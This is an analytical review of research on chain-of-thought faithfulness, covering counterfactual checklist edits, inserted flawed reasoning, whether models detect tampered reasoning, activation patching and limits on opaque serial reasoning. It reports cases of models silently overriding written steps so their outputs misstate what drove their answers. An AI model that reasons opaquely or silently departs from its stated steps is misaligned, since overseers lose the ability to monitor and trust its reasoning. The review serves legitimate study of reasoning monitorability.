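A model that has an answer early can still change it in response to later text. In the addition test, DeepSeek-R1 must usually have had the right sum before it wrote its solution, but random content in that solution still led it to wrong answers. Having an answer early makes it possible for a model to bypass its written steps, but finding out whether it does requires editing those steps.

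Li, Yang and colleagues found that the internal signal and the text agreed least where reasoning raised accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and task. If early answers came from easy tasks, one would expect the opposite. But the correlation comes almost entirely from ProsQA, where models scored near zero when they answered directly and above 94% with reasoning. Without ProsQA, it is +0.09. A model that can't answer without reasoning is unlikely to have the answer before it starts, so on ProsQA the logit lens is probably detecting something weaker than a settled answer.

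Somov and colleagues could test the prediction more directly with data they already have. They know which AVeriTeC claims each model judged correctly without a checklist, and which verdicts followed an edited checklist. If being able to judge a claim unaided leads a model to bypass the checklist, it should ignore counterfactual edits more often on the claims it got right without one.

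## Why a model may resist an edit, and whether that is a fault

In the CRUXEval example, the altered trace implies 14, but the program returns 8. A model that still answers 8 fails the edit test even though its answer is correct.

The same objection applies to every counterfactual edit. The edit makes a correct structure false, so a model that keeps its answer may be correcting an error. The student in the silicon example, for instance, had explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy. A human grader who saw that item marked False might well change it back to True.

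The objection is stronger on some benchmarks than on others because Somov and colleagues' instructions define the answer differently. The last column repeats the failure rates among self-consistent cases.

| Benchmark | What the instructions ask for | Failed after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabFact | the result of running the query | 25% |
| RiceChem | the number of items marked True | 28% |
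| AVeriTeC | a verdict based on the checklist | 35% |
| CRUXEval | the program's return value | 51% |

On TabFact and RiceChem, the instructions define the answer by the structure, so a model that departs from the structure also disobeys its instructions. On CRUXEval, the model is instructed to simulate a program, so the true return value is a reasonable answer. Failure rates are lowest where the argument for excusing the model is weakest, and highest where that argument is strongest. This is only suggestive, because the four tasks differ in many other ways. The standard instructions also never mention that anyone might edit the structure, and Somov and colleagues acknowledge that a model may therefore treat a conflict between structure and input as a mistake in the prompt.

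### What the editor needs

The teacher changed False to True because she accepted "sucks the warmth out of you" as an explanation of heat flow. A doctor might correct a checklist because of something the patient said that isn't in the notes. Both edits conflict with the model's reading of its input, and both may be right. If the model ignores the edit and relies on its own reading, the teacher gets a sheet with four items marked True but a grade of 3.

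She could accept an override if the model added a note explaining why it had kept the 3. She could then insist on the 4 or reconsider her edit. Without a note, she may not notice the override, especially if she is grading a hundred answers. A silent override is therefore a fault for her purposes, even when the model is right about the student.

A counterfactual edit has to be false to test whether a model depends on its intermediate structure. If the edited structure were true, the model could reach the right answer either by following it or by working directly from the input, and nobody could tell which it had done. Researchers can use false edits to measure dependence without believing that models should follow false checklists.

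### Which edits models follow more often

If models resist edits because the edits are false, they should follow corrections more readily, since corrections agree with the input.

Suppose a model follows the structure with probability f. Otherwise it answers from the input, and it gets the right answer that way with probability a. After a counterfactual edit, the model passes only if it follows the structure, so its success rate is f. After a correction, both routes can lead to the right answer, and the success rate is

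$$f + (1-f)\,a.$$

With f = 0.6 and a = 0.7, the model would pass 60% of the time after counterfactual edits and 88% of the time after corrections.

Somov and colleagues found instead that most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and also appeared on CRUXEval, while the two rates were closest on AVeriTeC. Models followed corrections less often even though some corrections are easier to pass because they leave the implied answer unchanged. The researchers conclude that it is easier to disrupt a model's answer than to repair it.

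### Corrections go to the cases the model got wrong

That conclusion does not account for how cases end up in each group, because a model gets corrections only on structures it got wrong and counterfactual edits only on those it got right.

This undermines the prediction above. If a model misreads a student's answer while filling in the checklist, it will probably misread it again when it grades directly. In correction cases, a may therefore be close to zero instead of 0.7, which would remove the expected advantage of corrections. For example, Qwen-3 8B misread the second silicon student's answer as recognising that the fifth electron feels a higher core charge. The correct checklist therefore contradicted the model's reading, as a false one would have done.

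Selection can also make a model follow counterfactual edits at a higher rate than other edits. Suppose a model fills in the checklist correctly for 80 of 100 clear student answers and 20 of 100 muddled ones. It follows 80% of edits on clear answers and 40% on muddled ones, regardless of the kind of edit.

| | Clear answers | Muddled answers | Edits followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual edits | 80 | 20 | 72% |
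| Corrections | 20 | 80 | 48% |

The model appears to follow counterfactual edits far more readily, although the kind of edit has no effect on its behavior. Real cases could differ in this way if, for example, long queries and traces are harder both to write correctly and to work through.

Some of the rates are also imprecise. Somov and colleagues left out models with fewer than ten cases of either kind, but a rate near 50% from ten cases has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

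A fairer comparison would use only the cases where the model's own structure was wrong. The researchers could insert the correct structure in one run and a different false one in another, then see which the model follows more often. Both edits would contradict what the model wrote, but only the false one would also contradict the input.

The asymmetry observed so far counts against the idea that models check a structure against the facts and resist only false edits. It is consistent with models keeping their own reading, whether that reading is right or wrong.

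Evidence for this comes from questions that have no right answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between everyday options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's side of the conversation and checked whether the model's final choice agreed with the text.

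In all eight models, the odds of departing from the inserted text were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's usual preference. Some of this is built into the test, since a model has little reason to depart from text that matches its preference. But when researchers inserted an opposing argument into Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, the model departed from it in 48.6% of cases, and it can't have been correcting a factual error.

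### Flawed arguments in reasoning models

*RFEval*, the largest test of how models respond to false reasoning, covers 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 items in seven tasks. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument that has a hidden flaw and leads towards a wrong answer without stating it. GPT-5 screened 8,499 of these arguments and rejected 1,313. Each model first answers the question normally. It then receives the same question with the flawed argument already at the start of its reasoning, and continues from there.

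The researchers divide the output into reasoning, an optional explanation and a final answer. They use o3 to identify each part's stance, meaning the answer that it supports. A response has to meet two conditions:

- **Stance consistency:** each part must support the same answer as the part before it, or identify the specific flaw that justifies a change. In the second run, the inserted argument counts as the first part.
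- **Causal influence:** the model's new reasoning or its final answer must take a different stance from the one it took in the ordinary run.

In symbols, o is the ordinary output and o′ the output after the insertion. χ is 1 if an output is consistent, and κ is 1 if the insertion had an influence:

$$RF(o, o') = \mathbf{1}\left[\chi(o)=1,\ \chi(o')=1,\ \kappa(o,o')=1\right]$$

An item counts only if the inserted argument opposes the model's own reasoning, which it did 73% of the time.

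By this measure, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The ordinary outputs were rarely the cause. For example, Qwen3-32B's ordinary outputs were consistent 99% of the time, but the model met all the conditions on only 73% of items. Models that write checklists show a similar drop from ordinary use to edited runs.

The tasks differed widely. The last column gives the share of human judgements that approved the inserted arguments, based on 20 judgements per task.

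| Task | Faithful | Arguments approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 24% | 65% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 75% |
| Questions about medical abstracts | 52% | 100% |
| Claims about scientific tables | 58% | 95% |
| Reviewing papers | 58% | 100% |
| Logic | 58% | 95% |
| Legal decisions | 70% | 100% |

*RFEval* attributes the low scores in code and mathematics to the tasks themselves, because a model has to fix any error to reach a working program or a correct number, whereas a legal question allows several defensible lines of argument. But these two tasks also had the weakest inserted arguments. If an argument doesn't clearly lead to a wrong answer, a model may reach another answer with no obvious flaw to identify. Twenty judgements are too few to show how much this affected the scores.

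### Open and silent overrides

A model can depart from the inserted argument openly or silently. In one legal example, the inserted argument is that a confession is inadmissible if the suspect was not in custody. Magistral-Small continues with "But wait—is that always true? Actually, no!" and explains why only an involuntary confession is necessarily inadmissible. A reader can see where the reasoning changed and judge whether the change was justified. The output therefore passes the consistency condition even though its conclusion contradicts the argument.

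In another example, a seller withdraws a piano from an auction "without reserve" after a single low bid. The inserted argument is that he is free to reject any bid. gpt-oss-20b restarts its analysis without mentioning this argument and chooses a different option, which is also wrong. *RFEval* calls this a silent correction and counts it as unfaithful because the output doesn't explain why the second line of reasoning replaced the first.

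However, the final score doesn't always count an open override as faithful. Suppose a model normally answers A, the inserted argument points to C, and the model identifies the flaw and returns to A. The model has been consistent, but neither its reasoning nor its answer differs from the ordinary run, so it fails the causal influence condition and the formula counts it as unfaithful. The formula counts the Magistral response as faithful only if the model ordinarily gives a different answer.

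Every item that fails only on causal influence must be an open override of this kind. The inserted argument opposed the model's usual stance, the model returned to that stance, and it could be consistent only by identifying the flaw. *RFEval* reports what share of each model's failures came from a lack of causal influence, so we can estimate how much these overrides affect the scores. The last column below counts all of those failures as faithful, which gives an upper limit because some may also have been inconsistent.

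| Model | Faithful | Failures from lack of influence | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 39% | 84% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super 49B | 69% | 46% | 83% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 64% | 20% | 71% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61% | 6% | 64% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 59% | 38% | 75% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 58% | 11% | 63% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 56% | 21% | 65% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 46% | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 13% | 50% |
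| gpt-oss-20b | 32% | 29% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 36% | 54% |
| Magistral-Small | 26% | 75% | 81% |

Magistral-Small has the lowest score, but it could be among the best if open overrides counted as faithful. The two gpt-oss models would still do badly. In more than 85% of the cases where their output became inconsistent after the insertion, the inserted argument conflicted with the model's own reasoning, as in the piano example. Size doesn't predict the scores well, since the larger Qwen3 model did much better than the smaller one while the larger gpt-oss model did slightly worse.

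The same problem affects *RFEval*'s finding about training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results such as correct answers. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness score from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. *RFEval* suggests that these rewards favour correct answers and proper formatting without encouraging coherent reasoning.

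But the fully trained MiMo model is also one of the two models whose failures came mostly from a lack of causal influence. Up to 37% of all its results could be cases where it identified the flaw and returned to its original answer. Reinforcement learning may have made it better at catching errors, which would hardly count as a loss of faithfulness in the ordinary sense. Deciding between these explanations would require the same breakdown for the model before reinforcement learning.

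Somov and colleagues can't separate open overrides from silent ones, because after an edit the model can write only its answer. For CRUXEval, the instructions also forbid any text besides the trace and the answer. A model that would have explained its disagreement, as Magistral did, has to override the structure silently. Their failure rates therefore measure how often the answer departs from the structure in this format, not how often a model would conceal its disagreement if it were allowed to explain it.

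### Models often continue from bad reasoning

The objection to counterfactual edits assumes that models can spot a false step and recover from it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that recovery is often poor. They tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on maths, science and coding questions. They inserted four kinds of text into the models' reasoning:

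- rambling with no useful information
- reasoning about an entirely different question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question

For example, one question asked for p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5. The altered version asked for p(6), where p has degree 3.

Yang and colleagues found that the larger models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly when asked to judge it, but often failed to recover when the same text appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case, inserted text cut a model's accuracy by 92% relative to its original value. The models were poor even at judging wrong solutions to the right question. An edited checklist is most like these wrong solutions, since it addresses the right student's answer but contains a mistake.

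The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant insertion. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant line of reasoning. It re-examined its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check details within the wrong problem. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on these short insertions, and the smallest scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

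Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted text helped most when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

These are early-2025 models, and newer ones may recover better. The results still make a successful edit harder to interpret. A model may follow inserted text because it tends to continue whatever comes before, without checking the text or treating it as a basis for its answer. On RiceChem, this tendency alone isn't enough to pass, because the model must also write the correct count. In free-form reasoning, the inserted text may lead almost all the way to an answer, so continuing it can look the same as reasoning from it.

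### Whether models notice the edit

A model could also resist an edit because it detects that someone has tampered with its output. If so, edit tests would partly measure its response to tampering and would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this with four open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They changed half of the chains of thought and asked the models which ones were modified. Even with this warning, accuracy was generally only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were not significantly above chance even after the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models didn't flag changes.

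The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. When Napa and colleagues told them that a step had changed and asked which one, they identified paraphrased or deleted steps less than 10% of the time on general-knowledge questions. They located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. In a separate test of whether they could detect an insertion at all, accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step.

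Changing one True to False is a subtler edit than most of these. The failures that Somov and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to be due to models recognising the tampering, especially as most of the models are smaller and older.

Wang and colleagues found better detection in some leading models. They asked each model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text appeared, and never reported an insertion where there was none. With stronger prompting, it recognised up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But when the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, almost none mentioned that someone had replaced a turn.

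Whether a model detected inserted text was nearly unrelated to whether it resisted that text, with a correlation of 0.08. When text opposing its preference was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its preference without recognising the insertion in 25% of cases, and recognised the insertion but went along with it in another 11%. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models more likely to recognise it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Whether the text opposed the model's preference mainly affected resistance. A researcher therefore can't rule out resistance by showing that a model failed to detect an edit.

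### Whether inserted text counts as the model's own

Edit tests assume that a model treats the inserted text as its own. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers insert the text. They can't insert text into the reasoning of many closed models, so *RFEval* tested two of these models by presenting the flawed argument as an earlier reply and asking the model to continue. On mathematics, GPT-5.1 scored 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87%.

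*RFEval* warns against comparing these scores with the others, because GPT-5.1 often treated the inserted argument as the user's. Claude did the same in at least one case, where the argument gave a wrong formula for the number of diagonals in an octagon. Claude called it "the user's reasoning", corrected it and got the right answer, 20. A person can reject someone else's argument without being inconsistent, so this kind of test is weak evidence of whether a model's answers depend on its own steps.

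Claude's results also raise a doubt about the scoring. They show causal influence in 99.6% of cases, but a model that corrects errors and returns to its usual answers should often fail that condition. If the scoring differed from the published formula, the upper limits calculated above may be wrong.

Somov and colleagues place text directly in the model's reply, which avoids the explicit change of speaker, but models may still process such text differently from their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is higher when the probabilities for the next token are more spread out. When five models read responses to the same 20 prompts, each had the lowest entropy on its own responses. This effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The researchers traced part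 of it to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was. When models explicitly reported that someone had inserted text, they relied on a different mechanism.

An edit could make a model less certain of its answer even if its output never mentions anything unusual. This might contribute to the asymmetry between corrections and counterfactual edits. On TabFact and CRUXEval, a correction replaces the model's query or trace with one from the dataset, which may be unfamiliar to the model, while a counterfactual edit changes only a small part of the model's own text. But unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry is just as clear on RiceChem, where the template fixes the wording of every checklist item and only the marks can differ.

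## Evidence that written steps do carry the answer

A model can ignore an edited step only if it can reach an answer another way. The best reason to expect answers to follow the written steps is that some calculations are too long for a model to do without writing anything down.

### Why long calculations need written steps

A ball is hidden under one of five cups, and the cups are then swapped a hundred times. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it one swap at a time. Cleverer methods combine the swaps in pairs, but these also need more rounds as the number of swaps grows.

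A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers. Information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but it can get from a high layer back to a low one only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the bottom layer. Once the model has written "after swap 50: cup 3", its next calculation can begin from cup 3. A row of dots can't carry a result in this way, because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that dots didn't improve accuracy.

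In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove this formally for a transformer whose number of layers and numerical precision stay fixed as the input gets longer. If the transformer has to answer at once, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided that its activations also grow slightly with the input.

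The theorem describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but training may not find them. The idea that some problems are inherently serial also rests partly on conjecture. Tracking five shuffled objects lies outside AC⁰, but mathematicians only conjecture that it lies outside TC⁰, the larger class that applies when a transformer's precision can grow with the input.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on problems of this kind: tracking permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

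How much a real model can do between two written tokens is a separate question, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, try to answer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out without passing through something readable, such as a written token. For a standard transformer it grows in proportion to

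$$L\,(\log T + \log D),$$

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the length of each activation list. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes only about log₂ n rounds. Google's Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490, and Gemma 3 27B at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth limit.

This limit still seems to apply to newer models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a similar measure has grown slowly across open-weight models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4. The argument would fail for designs that feed activations, rather than chosen tokens, back into the bottom layer, because these could reason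 at length without writing anything readable.

The argument is much weaker for a structure like the teacher's checklist, because it implies only that a long calculation must pass through some written tokens, not necessarily those in the form. A reasoning model could do the work in its chain of thought and fill in the form afterwards. The argument also gives little reason to think that a model depends on a short form. Li and colleagues prove that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model remains limited to AC⁰, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that such short chains add little. These results don't give a minimum length for any particular model, but the argument alone is no reason to expect eight checklist items to be a bottleneck.

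### Replacing numbers in a long multiplication

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply two four-digit numbers by the school method, writing out each digit and carry and then adding the partial products. They also trained it to find the path through a grid of numbers that has the largest sum, moving only right or down. For this task, the model writes a second grid containing the best sum up to each cell. The fixed layout makes these steps more like an execution trace than free-form reasoning.

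The model multiplied almost perfectly with written steps. Without them, its accuracy began to drop when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and it failed completely on larger numbers. Models trained on steps containing only numbers and symbols did about as well, so most of the words in the steps were unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced one number in the model's written steps with a random number of the same length, keeping the first digit if there were two or more. They deleted everything after the change, let the model continue, and compared its answer with the correct result of calculating from the altered number. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7. The model then wrote 59,471, which is correct given the altered carry, instead of 59,451.

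The table gives the results for multiplication.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer followed the change | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Model took a shortcut past the changed number | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Model added the partial products wrongly | 767 | 7.7% |
| A partial product didn't match its written digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Other errors | 62 | 0.6% |

The shortcuts mostly occur when the model multiplies by 0 or 1. In one example, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the working for 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still wrote the original product. It could copy 7967 from the question instead of assembling the product from the digits. So even when the model needs written steps to do a calculation, it may bypass the easy ones.

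This breakdown separates bypassing from miscalculation, which the checklist experiments couldn't do. Shortcuts account for about 13% of cases and addition errors for 8%. The mismatched partial products could be either.

In some of the successes, though, the model only had to copy the changed number into its answer, because the numbers that Zhu and colleagues could replace included the final result at the end of the written working.

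The success rate was higher on the grid task, but changing a number in a grid often doesn't change the correct answer. For example, one of the printed grids has a best sum of 498, which would stay the same if 349 in the bottom row became 312, because the best path would still avoid that cell. A model that ignored the change would pass. Unless the researchers excluded such cases, the grid results make the model look more responsive than it is.

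Zhu and colleagues compare the written numbers to variables in a computer program, which later steps read and use. Their results support this comparison for a small model trained to multiply by one procedure on tens of thousands of problems. A general-purpose model filling in an unfamiliar form may behave differently.

### How activation patching works

Editing a number changes the text, and the model then reads the new text from the beginning. Activation patching leaves the text alone and changes what the model has computed from it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts:

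1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position, overwrite the activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", the activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If it still answers "Rome", either the information was elsewhere or later positions had already received it at a lower layer. Researchers usually repeat the third step at many layers and positions.

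*Bypassing the Rationale* measured how far the probability of the reference answer fell after a patch. Almost any damage to a model can lower that probability, but damage is much less likely to shift the answer to "Paris" by accident, so that shift is stronger evidence.

### Patching the steps of a lookup

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave every patch a target of this kind. Their prompts list facts about invented words, which the model can't know from training. If the list includes "The vorn of Talbek is Grunkum" and "The pell of Grunkum is Osmiv", and the question asks for the pell of the vorn of Talbek, the model writes Grunkum as step 1 and Osmiv as step 2, then answers Osmiv.

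The researchers also run a version of the prompt in which the vorn of Talbek is Drisp, and save the activations at the point where the model writes "Drisp". They then insert these activations into the original run at the point where the model wrote "Grunkum". The original list also contains "The pell of Drisp is Kelloth", so if the model uses the content of step 1, its answer should change to Kelloth. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call a step load-bearing only if the answer changes to the target, which here is Kelloth.

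The experiment used 250 questions that each take two to six lookups, or hops. It included only runs in which the model answered correctly in the right format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the main patching results from layer 8 of 36.

| What the researchers changed | Answer changed to the target |
| --- | --- |
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
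| Activations at a random position outside the step | 11.3% |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% |

Patching the prompt fact sets the ceiling, because even changing the fact that the step is derived from doesn't always produce the target. Patching the written step came close, at 76.9 compared with 83. That is 93% of the ceiling, though Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put it at about 96%. In this task, the written steps carry most of the information that determines the answer.

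The effect appeared only in early and middle layers and was gone by layer 20, presumably because information from the step had already reached later positions by then. Averaging over all layers, as *Bypassing the Rationale* did, would have hidden much of the effect.

About a quarter of the planned changes are less demanding than the rest because they alter the last step of a lookup. That step contains the answer, so the model only has to repeat the changed answer. The last step is one of two steps in a two-hop question, but only one of six in a six-hop question.

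This matters most for Qwen3-1.7B, whose load-bearing rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's written steps become narration as the task gets harder. But longer questions contain proportionally fewer of the easy last steps, and a patch at an early step succeeds only if the model gets every remaining lookup right. A model that used its steps but often made mistakes would show a similar fall. Qwen3-1.7B's text-editing score was only 9 to 19 points higher at each length, so at six hops it must have missed the target more than half the time even when the researchers changed the written word. The fall therefore seems more likely to come from trouble with long chains of lookups than from ignoring the steps.

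Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so the decline isn't inevitable. But two small models from one family are too few to establish how much answers depend on the written steps as model size changes.

### Why text editing gives a higher score

On the same questions and steps, text editing produced the target 11.4 percentage points more often than patching. The difference was 20.2 points on two-hop questions and 6.6 on six-hop ones. Only the text edit succeeded in 111 cases, and only the patch in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how far answers depend on steps, especially on easy questions, and that users should treat its scores as upper bounds.

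They reason that when an edit changes the answer, the model may just be rereading a transcript that has become inconsistent. This concern is fair if the aim is to discover what the model computed in the original run. But a written step would normally affect the answer by being reread. If the teacher changes a False to True in the checklist and the grade changes to match, it makes no difference to the teacher whether the model reread the checklist or had relied on it all along.

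The patch also changes less than the text edit. The edit removes the old word, but a patch at layer 8 leaves it in the text, where later tokens can still attend to it in the first few layers. If the old and new words have different numbers of tokens, the patch replaces only part of the step. These limitations could prevent a patch from changing the answer even when the model depends on the step.

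The results at layer 4 suggest that this accounts for much of the difference. A patch that low in the network is nearly the same as swapping the word, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge, so it should score almost as well as a text edit. But it scored 78.3%, about 10 points lower. The true dependence in this task probably lies between the two measures, and it is reasonably cautious to treat the text-editing score as an upper bound. Other text-editing results aren't necessarily too high by 11 points, because the difference varied even within this task.

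### Values that a model uses only once it has written them

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) used patching to study how Qwen2.5-7B solves two-step sums in which one equation sets b and another uses b to get the answer a. When the model wrote b before a, replacing the part of its activations that represented b at the written digit changed a as predicted in 81% of pairs of problems. Shalev Merin considers this result close to guaranteed because the digit is already in the text.

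The runs without written steps are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of these problems correctly without them. For pairs that it had answered correctly, Shalev Merin replaced the model's activations in every layer at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer. Only 0.2–0.3% of answers changed to what a carried value of b would imply. Replacing the activations at one of the original digits changed the answer this way in 88–90% of pairs. The model therefore wasn't passing b along by itself, although it may have carried a weak trace of the answer. It mostly went back to the original digits late in its computation.

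This is consistent with an earlier claim by Kudo and colleagues that models compute such results only while writing their reasoning. It doesn't prove the claim, because when the model did write its steps, the test couldn't show whether it already held b before writing them.

Shalev Merin also gives a reason to be careful with the evidence for early commitment, which is that a value can be easy to read from a model's activations at a point where it plays no part in the answer. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of a given city's country. At the last token of the prompt, the country was readable from the activations with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing all the activations at that token had no effect on the answer through layer 20.

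### Blocking access to the numbers

*KisMATH* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) blocked 15 open models from attending to parts of the reasoning in maths solutions written by OpenAI's o3. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, blocking the mathematical expressions changed the first token of the answer 70.9% of the time, while blocking all the surrounding text changed it 10.3% of the time. On harder problems the difference was mostly not statistically significant, perhaps because the words there contain more of the reasoning.

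The blocked expressions include any that state the final result, so blocking them stops a model from copying the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models were getting their answers from the worked solution, but not that they were using every step. It also removes information instead of replacing it, so there is no predicted answer to compare with the new one.

### Recovering answers from hidden states

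In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step. They then inserted single hidden states (the activations at each layer) from these runs into runs where the model had to answer directly. Llama got 8.7% of the problems right directly and 84.6% with written steps. Inserting hidden states recovered the correct answer for 99.5% of problems, including many that Llama had got wrong with its written steps. For Qwen the figure was 99.7%.

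But a problem counts as recovered if any one of its patches works. The researchers tried patching every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, so 200 tokens in a 32-layer model would give about 3,200 attempts. Individual patches succeeded far less often, roughly a quarter to a third of the time for most groups of layers. When they replaced the hidden states behind successful patches with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer.

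In Llama, patches gave the right answer 62.5% of the time when they led to full step-by-step reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when they led to a bare answer, which is barely better than no patch at all. States from early in the reasoning worked best, but only when the model had space to write a long continuation. The model had written very little when those states were taken, so they are very unlikely to have contained a finished solution. They may mainly have carried over the instruction to reason step by step.

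Mehrafarin and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the hidden states contain enough information to solve the task. Alternatively, the patch may mostly get the model to write its steps after all, and the model may need those steps to reach the answer. That would support the bottleneck view, though not in the way the paper's title suggests. The follow-up *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) finds that a simple classifier can distinguish successful states from unsuccessful ones. The classifier could be detecting either a partial solution or a readiness to reason.

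### Shared concepts and internal structures

Two other studies find causally important structure inside models, but neither tests the written steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare a model's activations when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They treat these features as concepts, remove the ones active in both runs from the direct run, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

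Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of random active features had almost no effect. For Qwen3-8B on logic questions, removing the shared concepts had 96% of the effect of removing every active concept. Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence of faithful reasoning. They also found that some important concepts never appeared in the written reasoning.

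The test shows that the two answers have a common basis inside the model, but it does not show whether the written reasoning produced the second one. A model that decides first and writes a justification afterwards would probably pass easily, since both answers would come from the same decision. The study also includes only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which are those where the written steps are least necessary.

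In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". In the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 70B, they found a limited set of directions in the activations that represents how concepts relate to one another. When they scrambled the new description and patched in only this part of the activations from a run with the original prompt, they restored up to 98% of the lost log-probability of the correct word. When they scrambled the examples instead, patching restored 88% to 91%.

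Removing this part of the activations lowered the model's performance but didn't make it collapse, so the model still had other ways to reach the answer. The task involves no written steps, so the result shows that a model can build and use an organised intermediate representation internally. A model would need such a representation to answer without a checklist, which weakens the case that the checklist is a bottleneck.

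### Conditions that the positive results share

The best evidence that written steps carry the answer comes from the multiplications and the invented-word lookups. In both tasks, the model has little chance of guessing the answer from the input. Qwen-2.5-1.5B couldn't multiply four-digit numbers directly, and general knowledge can't supply an invented fact such as the pell of Grunkum. When the answer was easy to get from the input, as in multiplying by 1, the model again bypassed its steps.

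Each step also depends explicitly on an earlier one. A changed carry alters the next digit, and a changed name alters the next lookup, so the change spreads through everything the model writes afterwards. Items on a chemistry checklist don't depend on each other, so changing one can affect the grade only if the model goes back and counts them.

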